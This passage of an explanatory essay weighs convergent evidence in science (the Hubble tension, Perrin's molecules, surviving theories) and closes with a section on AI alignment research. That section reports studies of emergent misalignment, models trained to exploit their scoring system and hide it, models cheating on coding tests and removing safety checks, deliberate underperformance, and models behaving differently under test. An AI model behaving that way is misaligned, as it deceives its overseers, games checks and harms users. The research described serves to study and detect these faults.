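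| Cosmic microwave background, 2025 | 67.24 ± 0.35 | Size of the early sound waves and the standard model |

The first value and the last two come from Casertano, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *The Local Distance Network*. About forty specialists, some from competing groups, met in Bern to combine the local measurements. Before calculating anything, they voted on which methods to rely on and agreed to publish the result whatever it was. Their combined value differs from the microwave background value by 7.1 standard deviations.

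Estimates of the Hubble constant based on the early universe agree well with one another, and so do direct local ones. *Cracks in the Standard Cosmological Model* (2026) observes that the early-universe results are all low and the local ones all high. But the results in each group also share assumptions. *Hubble tension* (2026) points out that the local methods have calibrators in common, and that the early-universe results would all be wrong if the standard model were wrong. *Cosmology since the first Astro/Cosmo Moriond meeting* (2026) says that the distance ladder based on Cepheids, a type of pulsating star, could still contain an unknown error. Casertano and colleagues found that leaving out the Cepheids hardly changed their result, so an error in the Cepheid measurements would have to be matched by similar errors elsewhere.

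The measurement from lensed quasars doesn't rely on the ladder, but it isn't enough to settle the matter alone. Its value is about one standard deviation below the local value and 1.7 standard deviations above the value from the microwave background. When Birrer and colleagues combined it with two other methods that avoid the ladder, the result was 2.7 standard deviations from the prediction based on the Planck satellite's data.

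CODATA's remedy would not help here. Averaging the first and last values in the table, and widening the error until they are consistent, gives about 68.2 ± 2.3. An average was useful for the kilogram because laboratories needed a common standard, but there is no similar need for a common Hubble constant. The average would also hide the possibility that both measurements are right and the standard model is wrong.

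Whether measurements agree also depends on how precise they are. *The Hubble tension* (2026) describes an earlier dispute that ended around 2000 with a value of 72 ± 8. All four values in the table lie within that range, so astronomers would have counted them as agreeing then. The values disagree now because the errors have shrunk.

### Can anyone weigh discordant evidence?

Stegenga uses cases like this to object to arguments from robustness. If evidence from different methods usually conflicts, it doesn't help much to know how strong agreeing evidence would be. *Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2022) quotes him as calling robustness "worse than useless" in such cases, because different kinds of evidence can't be combined coherently.

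He supports this with a theorem from voting theory. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining voters' rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Suppose three methods each rank three hypotheses by how well the evidence supports them. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A and the third C, A, B. Two of the three methods favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A, so a majority vote has no winner. Lehtinen (2013), in *On the Impossibility of Amalgamating Evidence*, replies that combining evidence differs from voting in ways that make such a theorem irrelevant. That seems right, because voters count equally, whereas scientists can give more weight to more reliable methods and to stronger support.

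The practical objection is harder to answer, because scientists may disagree about which method is reliable. Even CODATA, whose data are all numbers with stated uncertainties, has no automatic procedure. One set of its slides, published by the BIPM, lists the steps as running the calculation, adjusting the uncertainties, and then "argue, re-run". Nielsen's three proposals were all defensible, and there was no statistical basis for choosing between them, although they led to similar values of h. When the evidence is as varied as an aeroplane's seating plan and clinicians' experience of influenza, the choice of weights could decide the answer. Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros (2024), in *Persistent evidential discordance*, conclude that discordance can lead to discoveries but also gives scientists rational grounds to disagree.

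*Robust and Discordant Evidence* defends robustness as an aim of inquiry. On this view, a conflict between results gives scientists something to investigate, and resolving it can leave them with better evidence than if the results had agreed from the start. Suppose, with invented figures, that two laboratories have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing if their value is right and a 5 per cent chance if it is wrong. Agreement is then 18 times as likely if the value is right as if it is wrong. If there is also a 20 per cent chance that the laboratories adjust their results to match, whether or not the value is right, that figure falls to 3.8. Laboratories that have published conflicting results are less likely to be adjusting them, so if they later agree, the figure should be closer to 18.

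That holds only if they resolve the conflict honestly. A laboratory that looks for errors only until the gap closes is adjusting its result to fit, so each correction needs evidence independent of the disagreement. PTB's correction had such evidence, because the unstable software was a fault regardless of NRC's result. PTB has also reported a difference of 14 to 24 micrograms between its own two weights in all three rounds, and still can't explain it.

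Nobody has found a comparable fault on either side of the Hubble constant disagreement, or a new theory that most cosmologists accept. Birrer and colleagues expect new observations with the James Webb Space Telescope to halve their error to about 1.5 per cent. If their value stayed at 71.1, it would then be more than three standard deviations above the microwave background value.

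## Have theories with convergent support lasted?

Whewell claimed in 1858 that no hypothesis with consilient support had ever proved false. His two favourite examples were Newton's theory of gravitation and the wave theory of light. Coko points out that neither is strictly true, so the claim fails for whole theories. But physicists still use many of the equations from both, so whether a theory with convergent support has lasted depends on which part of it one considers.

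### Newton's gravitation after Einstein

In Newton's theory, gravity is a force that acts instantly across empty space. Einstein's general theory of relativity (1915) replaced this force with the curvature of space and time. Matter causes the curvature, planets follow the straightest possible paths through curved space and time, and changes in gravity travel at the speed of light.

The two theories still give almost the same orbits. According to Newton, a planet alone with the Sun would retrace the same ellipse for ever. According to Einstein, the ellipse slowly turns, and in each orbit it turns by an angle of

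6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the length of the ellipse, and e measures how elongated the ellipse is. For Mercury, the angle is about a tenth of an arcsecond per orbit (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, so its ellipse turns by 43 arcseconds in that time. The Earth's ellipse turns by less than 4 arcseconds over the same period.

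Astronomers knew by 1859 that Mercury's orbit turned slightly more than Newton's theory allowed, but they had little reason to blame the theory. In 1846 they had explained a similar discrepancy in the path of Uranus by predicting an unseen planet, and had found Neptune close to the predicted place. Urbain Le Verrier, who had made one of those predictions, proposed another unseen planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but that planet did not exist.

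Newton's law of gravitation remains very accurate for slow bodies in weak gravity, but it does badly with light. If one treats light as a stream of fast particles, Newton's theory predicts that a ray grazing the Sun will bend by 0.87 arcseconds, half the correct figure. Nobody could have stated these limits before Einstein's theory.

The size of a discrepancy was also a poor guide to how much the theory had to change. Lyons (2015), in *The Oxford Handbook of Philosophy of Science*, contrasts Mercury's small deviation with a much larger discrepancy in physics today. Combining general relativity with quantum field theory, the theory of particles, gives a result that disagrees with the observed expansion of the universe by a factor of about 10^120.

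### Light without the ether

Augustin Fresnel, who developed the wave theory of light in the early nineteenth century, thought of it as a vibration in an elastic ether that filled all space. Siméon Poisson worked out that, if Fresnel was right, the shadow of a small disc should have a bright spot at its centre. Poisson meant this as an objection, but experiment confirmed the spot, and the 

result became a famous success for the theory.

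In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether and did not find the effect they expected. In 1905 Einstein published a theory that did not need the ether. Physicists also learned that light delivers its energy in separate units, now called photons, which the wave theory had not allowed for.

The wavelengths survived. Thomas Young's figures, from about 0.00042 millimetres for violet to 0.00068 for red, are close to modern ones. So did Fresnel's equations for reflection. For light that vibrates in the plane containing the incoming and reflected rays, the reflected wave's height, as a fraction of the incoming wave's, is

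tan(i − r) / tan(i + r)

where i is the angle at which the light arrives and r the angle at which it continues inside the glass, both measured from a line perpendicular to the surface. When i and r add up to 90 degrees, the lower tangent becomes infinite and the glass reflects none of this light. For ordinary glass this happens when i is about 56 degrees. Fresnel derived the equation from the ether, and James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetic fields gives exactly the same one.

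### Molecules after Perrin

Perrin's thirteen values for Avogadro's number gave much better support for the existence of separate molecules, and for their approximate number in a mole, than for any picture of what a molecule is like. Physicists later kept the first two claims but substantially revised their picture of molecules.

The hard-sphere model failed even for argon, Perrin's preferred gas. If molecules were hard spheres, a gas's viscosity would rise with the square root of its absolute temperature, so heating argon from 300 to 600 K would multiply its viscosity by 1.41. The measured factor is about 1.71. Real molecules attract each other at a distance and repel each other more strongly the closer they get. Faster molecules therefore come closer together before they are deflected, and behave like smaller spheres. Quantum mechanics later replaced the sphere with nuclei surrounded by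 a cloud of electrons with no sharp edge.

Avogadro's number is still the number of particles in a mole, although physicists corrected Perrin's value for it. Quantum mechanics did change the idea of a separate particle. In quantum mechanics, molecules do not follow exact paths, and two molecules of the same kind in the same state have no individual identity. But a sealed flask of gas still contains a definite number of molecules.

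| Theory | What lasted | What physicists gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's gravitation | The inverse-square law, for slow bodies in weak gravity | An instant force across empty space |
| Wave theory of light | Wavelengths, interference and Fresnel's equations | The elastic ether |
| Kinetic theory of molecules | Separate molecules and their approximate number | Hard spheres that obey classical mechanics |

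### Could anyone have told the parts apart?

Anyone can fill in that table now, but Stanford (2003) argues in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism* that the scientists who worked with such theories could not have done so, and that some of the best of them chose wrongly. His main example is Maxwell, who thought about the ether as carefully as anyone. Light takes time to travel from one body to another, and Maxwell asked where its energy is in the meantime. He concluded that "there must be a medium or substance in which the energy exists", and so considered the ether an indispensable part of the theory.

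The biologist August Weismann made a similar mistake about heredity in 1892. He reasoned that because skin and muscle differ, their cells must contain different hereditary material, which the embryo shares out as its cells divide, and he thought this conclusion "inevitable". Nearly all of a body's cells carry the same genes, but different types of cell use different ones.

Even in hindsight, it can be unclear whether a theory's success depended on its false parts. In 1824, Sadi Carnot worked out the conditions under which a heat engine does the most work, although he believed that heat was an indestructible fluid. Psillos argued that Carnot's result did not depend on this false belief, only on the impossibility of perpetual motion. Norton (2026), in *Small-r realism*, replies that Carnot could not have begun without the belief. Because he thought heat was indestructible, he assumed that an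 engine must pass it from something hot to something cold, as a mill passes water downhill. If heat can turn into work, that assumption needs another basis, and later physicists had to add a separate law to supply it.

In 1989 the philosopher of science John Worrall proposed trusting a successful theory's structure, mainly its equations, rather than its account of what the world is made of. Fresnel's equations fit this proposal perfectly, but Worrall admitted that they were unusual, because old equations more often survive only as approximations to new ones. Norton gives the example of converting positions and times for a moving observer. At the Earth's orbital speed of 30 kilometres per second, Newton's and Einstein's rules for lengths differ by about five parts in a billion, and the gap shrinks toward zero as the speed falls. But the low-speed limit also removes Einstein's most surprising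 claim, that two observers can disagree about which events happen at the same time.

Stanford objects that an equation can survive without describing anything important. Francis Galton's law of inheritance, from the 1890s, divided a child's hereditary material among all its ancestors. On each side of the family, the parent contributed a quarter, the grandparents together an eighth, the generation before them a sixteenth, and so on. The fractions still predict certain averages in a freely breeding population. But modern genetics doesn't use them to describe how inheritance works, since a child gets its genes from its two parents. Stanford groups Avogadro's number with these fractions, as mathematics that will be recoverable from future science "in some way, somewhere, somehow".

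He is right about Galton's fractions but not about Avogadro's number, which has kept its meaning as well as its approximate value. The number is more like a temperature or a mass. Norton gives a case that falls between Galton's fractions and Avogadro's number. When a kilogram of water boils at 100 °C, it takes in 2,256.5 kilojoules of heat. Dividing by the absolute temperature, 373.15 K, gives an increase in entropy of 6.05 kilojoules per kelvin. Nobody has seriously challenged this figure since the nineteenth century, but physicists still disagree about what entropy is.

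The way the evidence agreed gives some help in judging in advance which parts of a theory will last. Perrin's viscosity calculation assumed that molecules were hard spheres, but hardly any of his other calculations did, so a reader of his table in 1913 could have dropped that assumption and kept most of the agreement. Everyone who measured a wavelength, however, believed in the ether. Varying the method never tested it, and a rule of trusting whatever all the methods assume would have kept it. One could have asked instead whether anyone used the ether's properties to calculate the wavelength. Young needed only the spacing of the fringes and the distances in his apparatus. Mill had already complained that the ether was unproved, so a careful critic could at least have doubted it, but Mill could not have known whether physics would work without it.

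### The argument from replaced theories

Laudan made the best-known case against expecting successful theories to last. In a 1981 paper, he listed a dozen theories that were once successful and well confirmed, but whose central terms now seem to refer to nothing. They included the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the four humours of medicine, phlogiston, caloric and the ether. He concluded that a theory's success does not guarantee that the things it describes exist, or that it is even approximately true.

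Philosophers usually turn this into an induction. Most successful theories of the past proved false, so today's probably will too. Stanford's argument from unconceived alternatives starts from scientists' imaginations instead. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, sets it out in three steps:

1. Scientists in the past typically failed to think of serious alternatives to their favourite successful theories.
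2. So today's scientists probably fail to think of them too.
3. So nobody should believe today's best theories insofar as scientists reached them by eliminating the alternatives.

Stanford's objection applies to arguments from agreement to the extent that they work by ruling out other explanations of the agreement. Ruling out alternatives is safe when scientists know that their list of alternatives is complete.

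Magnus thinks that Stanford sometimes claims more than this. Suppose someone had proposed Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1785. No observation of the time could have told it apart from Newton's mechanics, because everything physicists had measured moved too slowly. But physicists would have had no reason to take it seriously, so Newton's theory was still better supported. They could therefore have been entirely reasonable in accepting Newton's theory and still wrong to expect it to last.

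Lyons's version of the argument doesn't use induction. If a realist holds that successful theories are approximately true, each successful theory that isn't approximately true is a counterexample, whether or not it is typical. This works well against Whewell, who said that there were no exceptions. It is less useful to someone deciding how far to trust a particular claim, who needs to know how often successful theories are approximately true.

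Laudan's list is also poor evidence about convergence. He chose theories for their success, and few of them had support comparable to Perrin's table. The humoral theory of medicine, for example, had no measured quantity on which many unrelated methods agreed. The ether is the hardest case for a defender of convergence, because it belonged to the wave theory of light, which Whewell had singled out for this kind of support.

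### Replies from the growth and sampling of science

The philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach answers that most of the replaced theories are old, while most scientific work is recent. He measures the work by the number of publications, which has doubled roughly every 15 to 20 years. If it doubles every 20 years, seven-eighths of all the work ever done was done in the last 60 years. Fahrbach argues that the best theories have been stable through this period, so the record looks good when weighted by the amount of evidence.

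Fahrbach's reply has two problems. First, if scientific output doubles at a steady rate, the last 60 years always contain seven-eighths of the work, so a physicist in 1890 could have used the same argument shortly before relativity and quantum theory. Second, more papers don't necessarily mean more kinds of evidence, since ten thousand papers that rely on one technique can all share its faults. The reply would be stronger if Fahrbach counted independent methods, though that would be far harder.

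Moti Mizrahi objected that Laudan had picked his examples because they failed. In 2013 he drew 40 theories and 40 laws at random from an inventory of each, and found that scientists had abandoned six of the theories (15 per cent) and five of the laws (12.5 per cent). With samples this small, the true rates could be from about 4 to 30 per cent. An inventory may also omit forgotten failures, and a law can count as a survivor even if it holds only approximately. Still, random selection is an improvement on Laudan's method, and it produced a much lower rate of failure.

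Norton thinks the induction from past failures is bad reasoning throughout. He says its examples are selective and come mostly from periods unlike the present. Following the philosopher Elay Shech, he adds that phlogiston and modern astronomy, for example, are not connected closely enough for the failure of one to be evidence about the other. The most serious fault, he says, following Psillos, is that the induction ignores the evidence for present theories. Astronomers should not doubt that the Earth goes round the Sun just because Ptolemy was wrong about it.

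Norton himself thinks that evidence can support a scientific claim very strongly but never make it certain, and that one has to judge each claim separately. He compares this to a person with 20,319 days left to live who assumes each morning that this day is not the last, and is right 20,318 times. The comparison shows why occasional failure is no reason to distrust everything. But it relies on a known life expectancy, and nobody has comparable figures for theories. Norton's objection also doesn't resolve Stanford's worry, because scientists judge the strength of their evidence against the alternatives they know.

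In *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2023), Peter Vickers proposes that a claim will last if at least 95 per cent of a large and diverse scientific community regards it as established fact. To apply this test, he and international colleagues developed very short surveys of scientists. In 2023 they emailed about 20,000 scientists the single statement that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19, and about 6,800 replied.

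Norton shares much of Vickers's optimism, but he points out that scientists' agreement only indicates that strong evidence exists and is not itself that evidence. If six thousand people have read the same few studies, their agreement doesn't amount to six thousand independent determinations. Surveying scientists also has no long record as a test. Nobody surveyed physicists about the ether in 1880, for example, and most of them would probably have called it established. Vickers could fairly answer that they were a small and rather uniform group, but that leaves open how large and varied a community has to be.

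### Counting the survivors

None of these replies compares theories that had convergent support with theories that did not, and nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Henrion and Fischhoff counted how often measured constants later moved by more than their stated errors, but they did not sort the constants by how many methods each value was based on.

The psychologists David Faust and Paul Meehl proposed a kind of study suited to this question. In *Cliometric Metatheory* (1992), Meehl called for random samples of episodes from the history of science, and remarked that hardly any historians or philosophers thought of the problem this way. Faust and Meehl (2002), in *Using Meta-Scientific Studies to Clarify or Resolve Questions*, explain that collecting examples isn't enough, because if history contains tens of thousands of episodes, a method that works only 1 per cent of the time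 will still provide hundreds of success stories. They suggest rating theories on features such as simplicity, precision and breadth, and using statistics to find which features predict long-term survival. Faust (2005), in *Why Paul Meehl will revolutionize the philosophy of science*, still described the programme as a "potential" contribution.

A study of convergence would have to start with claims fixed at a date, such as a random selection of sentences from the textbooks of 1900. Anyone who chose the sentences afterwards could produce almost any survival rate by picking ones like "yellow light has a wavelength of about 0.0006 millimetres", which has survived, or "light is a vibration of the ether", which has not. The equations in both of Whewell's examples have survived, although neither theory has survived whole.

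The researchers would then need a rule for counting methods. A strict rule would count Perrin's four radioactive values as one method, reducing his thirteen methods to ten. The people counting should use only what scientists knew in 1900. Different people, who have not seen the counts, should decide which claims survived, because they might be more lenient towards a claim they know had wide support. Perfect blinding is impossible, since any physicist will recognise the ether.

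The comparison would also need to use claims of similar age and importance. Scientists tend to test a claim in more ways when it already looks promising, so claims with convergent support might last longer for reasons unrelated to the convergence. But more testing also gives these claims more chances to fail, which would make them less likely to last.

A few cases can't replace such a study. If each claim has a chance p of failing, and the claims fail independently, the chance that all n of them survive is (1 − p)ⁿ. If all n do survive, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent.

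| Claims examined, all of which survived | Highest failure rate still compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Gravitation, light and molecules are only three cases. Even if all three count as successes because their equations and numbers lasted, the failure rate for convergent claims could be as high as 63 per cent. If twenty out of twenty claims had lasted, the rate could still be as high as one in seven. It would take even more cases to show that convergent claims fail less often than others. If 5 per cent of convergent claims failed, compared with 15 per cent of the rest, researchers would need about 140 claims of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

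These figures assume that the researchers drew the claims at random and that each could fail independently. But claims within one science often fail together. Einstein's work changed the accepted view of time, mass, gravity and the ether within about ten years, so twenty claims from the physics of 1900 would amount to far fewer than twenty independent tests.

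## Do interpretability, behavioural tests and theory agree about AI systems?

An AI system is aligned if it behaves as its developers and users intend. Most claims about alignment are only a few years old, so it is too early to count how many have lasted, but researchers can already check whether different kinds of evidence agree about them. The claims mostly concern large language models, which are neural networks that learn to continue text and can therefore answer questions.

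A behavioural test uses only a model's answers and actions. Researchers give the model a set of prompts and measure, for example, what share of its answers are harmful. A second language model usually grades the answers because there are often thousands of them, so the result depends partly on that grader. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) compared its grader with human raters on 320 answers and found close agreement about which were misaligned, with a kappa of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had answers scored for "evilness" from 0 to 100, and the correlation between grader and human scores was only 0.60. Graders may be better at deciding whether an answer is bad than how bad it is.

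Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. At each layer of the network, these form a list of several thousand numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. They look for directions in this space that correspond to some property, such as a hostile tone. They can then push the activations along a direction, which they call steering, and see whether the model's answers change. From this they make a claim about what inside the model produces its behaviour.

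Theory starts from assumptions about how training changes a model and predicts what a particular kind of training will do. Such a prediction tests those assumptions more strictly than an explanation worked out after the result is known.

### Bad examples with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on 6,000 requests for computer code paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Fine-tuning on matched examples of secure code did not have this effect. Betley's group called the effect emergent misalignment and published the work in *Nature* in January 2026.

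Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect with other data in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked the car-maintenance model for quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. Fine-tuning on correct advice in the same subjects did not cause misalignment. The effect also appeared when the group rewarded another model, o3-mini, for giving wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written example, which makes it less likely that the models were only picking up a malicious style from the text.

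Later work shows that the size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination. If a model misbehaved at a rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, its score was

(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise from 50 to 70 per cent, for example, scores 0.4, because the rate has covered two-fifths of the distance to 100 per cent. Average scores ran from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, which hardly changed, possibly because the group used low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method leaves the original weights alone and trains small additions to them. In Qwen3.8-27B, these additions reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of the 64 layers. If so, the model's resistance comes from the training method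 and may disappear with another one. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares LoRA with training all the weights, and calls the effect "method-conditional" in its title.

Most studies have used Betley's original eight questions, or an extended list of 56, and reported a single rate. Domingues and colleagues found that this rate tracks the overall size of the change well but often doesn't show what changed. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of misbehaviour. Models trained on insecure code averaged zero on the eight questions but scored 0.18 for discrimination. Measuring several faults separately is a sensible precaution, for the same reason that Campbell and Fiske wanted tests to tell different traits apart.

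Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found a different weakness. They trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Training on 40 safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment and prevent it from returning. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the group made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. Wang and colleagues had restored a misaligned GPT-4o with 120 examples of secure code. Answer length may not explain their result, because their data were different, but it is an obvious thing to check.

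### Is there a single cause inside the model?

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into simpler parts. It turns an activation a into a long list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild a from z. A common form of training minimises

‖a − D(z)‖² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the numbers in z)

where D(z) is the rebuilt activation and λ sets how strongly to favour short descriptions. Each number in z represents a feature, and each feature has a direction in the activation space. People find many of these features easier to interpret than the raw activations.

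The group's dictionary had 2.1 million features. They ran 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most. They steered the original model with each one and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment without making its answers incoherent. The strongest of these responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the group called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The change in this feature's activation also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

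The group used their behavioural test to choose the feature, so the agreement between the two is not fully independent evidence. The cases where the two disagreed are more informative. With health advice, the feature's activation rose when only 5 per cent of the training answers were wrong, but the behavioural test detected nothing until the share reached 25 per cent. GPT-4o models trained to cheat on programming tasks scored zero on the main test even though the feature's activation was elevated. Other tests showed that these models were more deceptive and more likely to remove safety checks. The researchers already suspected a problem because they had trained the models to cheat, but the feature corresponded to a fault that the main test had missed.

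Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues used a simpler method in 2025. They found a single direction by subtracting a model's average activations over aligned answers from its average over misaligned answers. According to Wang and colleagues, adding this direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it improved many different misaligned models. Soligo's group also compared directions from models trained on different data by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Most of the cosines were above 0.8. In a space with 5,000 dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine within 0.03 of zero.

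The OpenAI and Soligo groups studied different models, so they cannot compare their directions number by number. They agree more generally that pushing activations along one direction can increase or decrease broad misalignment.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components as well as a shared direction. They fine-tuned one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. They ranked each version's attention heads, which move information between words, by how far each head pushed the activations in the misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. All the top-five heads came from the same six layers, which contain 96 heads. If each top five had been drawn at random from those 96, all three lists would share three heads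 about once in 20 million tries.

Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the three versions had the same starting model and training method. The researchers also found the direction in each version using the same set of answers, all written by the medical version. To test the heads' effect, they replaced the output of each version's top five heads with that of the original model.

| Version | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
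|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads clearly matter, although these figures come from only nine prompts. The heads are not the whole cause, since some misalignment remained in every version.

Li and colleagues challenge the idea of one shared direction. In the model Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. Part of this gap may come from style, because a direction found by subtracting averages includes any difference between the two sets of answers, and models trained on code may answer in a different format. The group also found that the model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.3 per cent, but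 removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3 per cent. Style does not easily explain these opposite effects.

So the claim of a shared direction holds well for datasets of bad advice but fails for at least one model trained on code. The early studies could not easily have found this limit if they compared only similar datasets. Wang and colleagues saw a hint of it when their code-trained models activated a different mixture of features from the advice-trained ones.

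### Why does training favour the general solution?

A model that learns to give bad medical advice often behaves badly on other subjects too, and Domingues and colleagues describe three kinds of explanation for this. Some researchers think fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned persona that the model already contains. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn many such personas from the text they first train on. Fine-tuning rewards bad medical answers, and strengthening a misaligned persona makes those answers more likely, but it also makes bad answers to other questions more likely. Other researchers think the model generalises from the intention that the examples imply. A third group points to the training process and argues that general misalignment is easier to learn than narrow misalignment. A model that misbehaves only about medicine has to learn the bad behaviour and also learn to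 limit it to that subject.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this last idea by varying the learning schedule. They looked for a schedule that would fit the narrow data equally well but leave the model better behaved elsewhere, and did not find a convincing one. This supports the idea but does not prove it, because they may not have tried the right schedule.

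If the characters in the persona explanation come from a model's early training, changing that training might change the effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose early training had included different amounts and kinds of writing about AI. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets, including one that had been trained on extra text about well-behaved AI and had behaved better before fine-tuning. This counts against the idea that stories about bad AI are the source of the persona. But a model can also learn about villains from novels and crime reports, so a broader version of the persona explanation could still be right.

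Li and colleagues think the effect is ordinary generalisation. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's activation space. After fine-tuning, the models tended to give more evil answers to the closer prompts. The correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. In the original models it was only −0.07, so the closer prompts were not simply more provocative. The −0.73 slightly overstates how well the method works, because the group averaged scores over sets of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that worked best for each model.

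They also argue that this pattern rules out a general evil persona. When they told four models to act evil, without fine-tuning them, the average correlation nearly vanished. But the correlations varied widely, and Olmo's was −0.66, about the same as after fine-tuning. The result counts against a persona that is equally strong on every prompt, but fine-tuning could strengthen a persona most on prompts that resemble the training data, which would fit the pattern.

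*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) defends the persona explanation with experiments that inject the suspected directions into a model. The paper lists circularity as a possible failure and does not claim to have fixed it. It also acknowledges that its measures of broad and narrow misbehaviour come from the same alignment score, so an intervention that raises the score will affect both.

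Betley's group came across the original finding by accident, according to Li and colleagues. The persona features and shared directions were explanations of an effect that was already known. Some later work does make predictions. The distances that Li and colleagues measured were available before fine-tuning, although the researchers chose the best layer afterwards. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) estimates the probability of particular kinds of misalignment from the training data, using how often each kind appeared in weaker models and in the target model before fine-tuning. Its forecasts are significantly better than chance, and it finds harmful examples that OpenAI's filter misses. When the researchers used the forecasts to edit realistic training data, the models often did better on multiple-choice questions, but it was unclear whether their behaviour improved. Better-than-chance forecasts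 also don't show which explanation is right, because a forecaster can learn which data cause misalignment without learning why.

### Audits with a known answer

Researchers usually have no independent way to find out what a model is like inside. They can get around this by planting a fault, so that they know the right answer, and asking other people to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and not to reveal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then examined the model, and three found it. Wang and colleagues report that some of the teams used sparse autoencoders, an interpretability method, to identify the behaviour and trace it to the training data.

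One model with one objective is a small sample, and nobody can repeat the game with people who have learned the answer. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models and replaced the human teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret preference for Russian interests. The researchers planted the behaviour with either conversations that demonstrated it or invented documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to disclose it. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and finished each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, which is a generous standard.

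| Tools available to the agent | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation and summaries of automated behavioural tests | 30.9% |
| Conversation and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Conversation and prompts, written by a second model, that start the target's answer for it | 51.6% |
| Conversation and raw text, written by a second model, for the target to continue | 58.0% |

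The best tools used only the models' outputs. When the agent could give a model raw text to continue, it succeeded in more than 80 per cent of runs on models that had learned from documents, whichever training against disclosure they had. This tool helped much less with models that had learned from conversations. Interpretability tools helped with only some models. For models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against disclosure, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. With the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with conversation alone.

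The failures show that a tool can provide good evidence without leading to the right conclusion. In one case, features from a sparse autoencoder pointed to AI regulation, and the agent's successes with that behaviour rose from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. In another, the features pointed to the format of programming problems, which was directly relevant to a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent did not work out why they mattered. Steering towards honesty, by contrast, made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time on false leads.

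AuditBench gave the agent one additional kind of tool at a time, so it measures how useful each tool is, but not how often an answer is right when two tools agree on it. The researchers also note that planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow fine-tuning leaves clear traces in the activations. A method that can't find a fault in these models may also have missed faults in others. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another game from 2025, in which auditors with access only to a model's outputs could not reliably tell which models were deliberately underperforming.

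### When a model can recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is the possibility that a model recognises a test and behaves differently because of it, in which case its test results may not show how it behaves elsewhere. There is also a theoretical reason to expect this, because repeatedly training a model on the failures that tests detect may remove those failures or may only teach the model to hide them from those tests. The model's answers would look the same in both cases, so evidence from inside the model could be especially useful.

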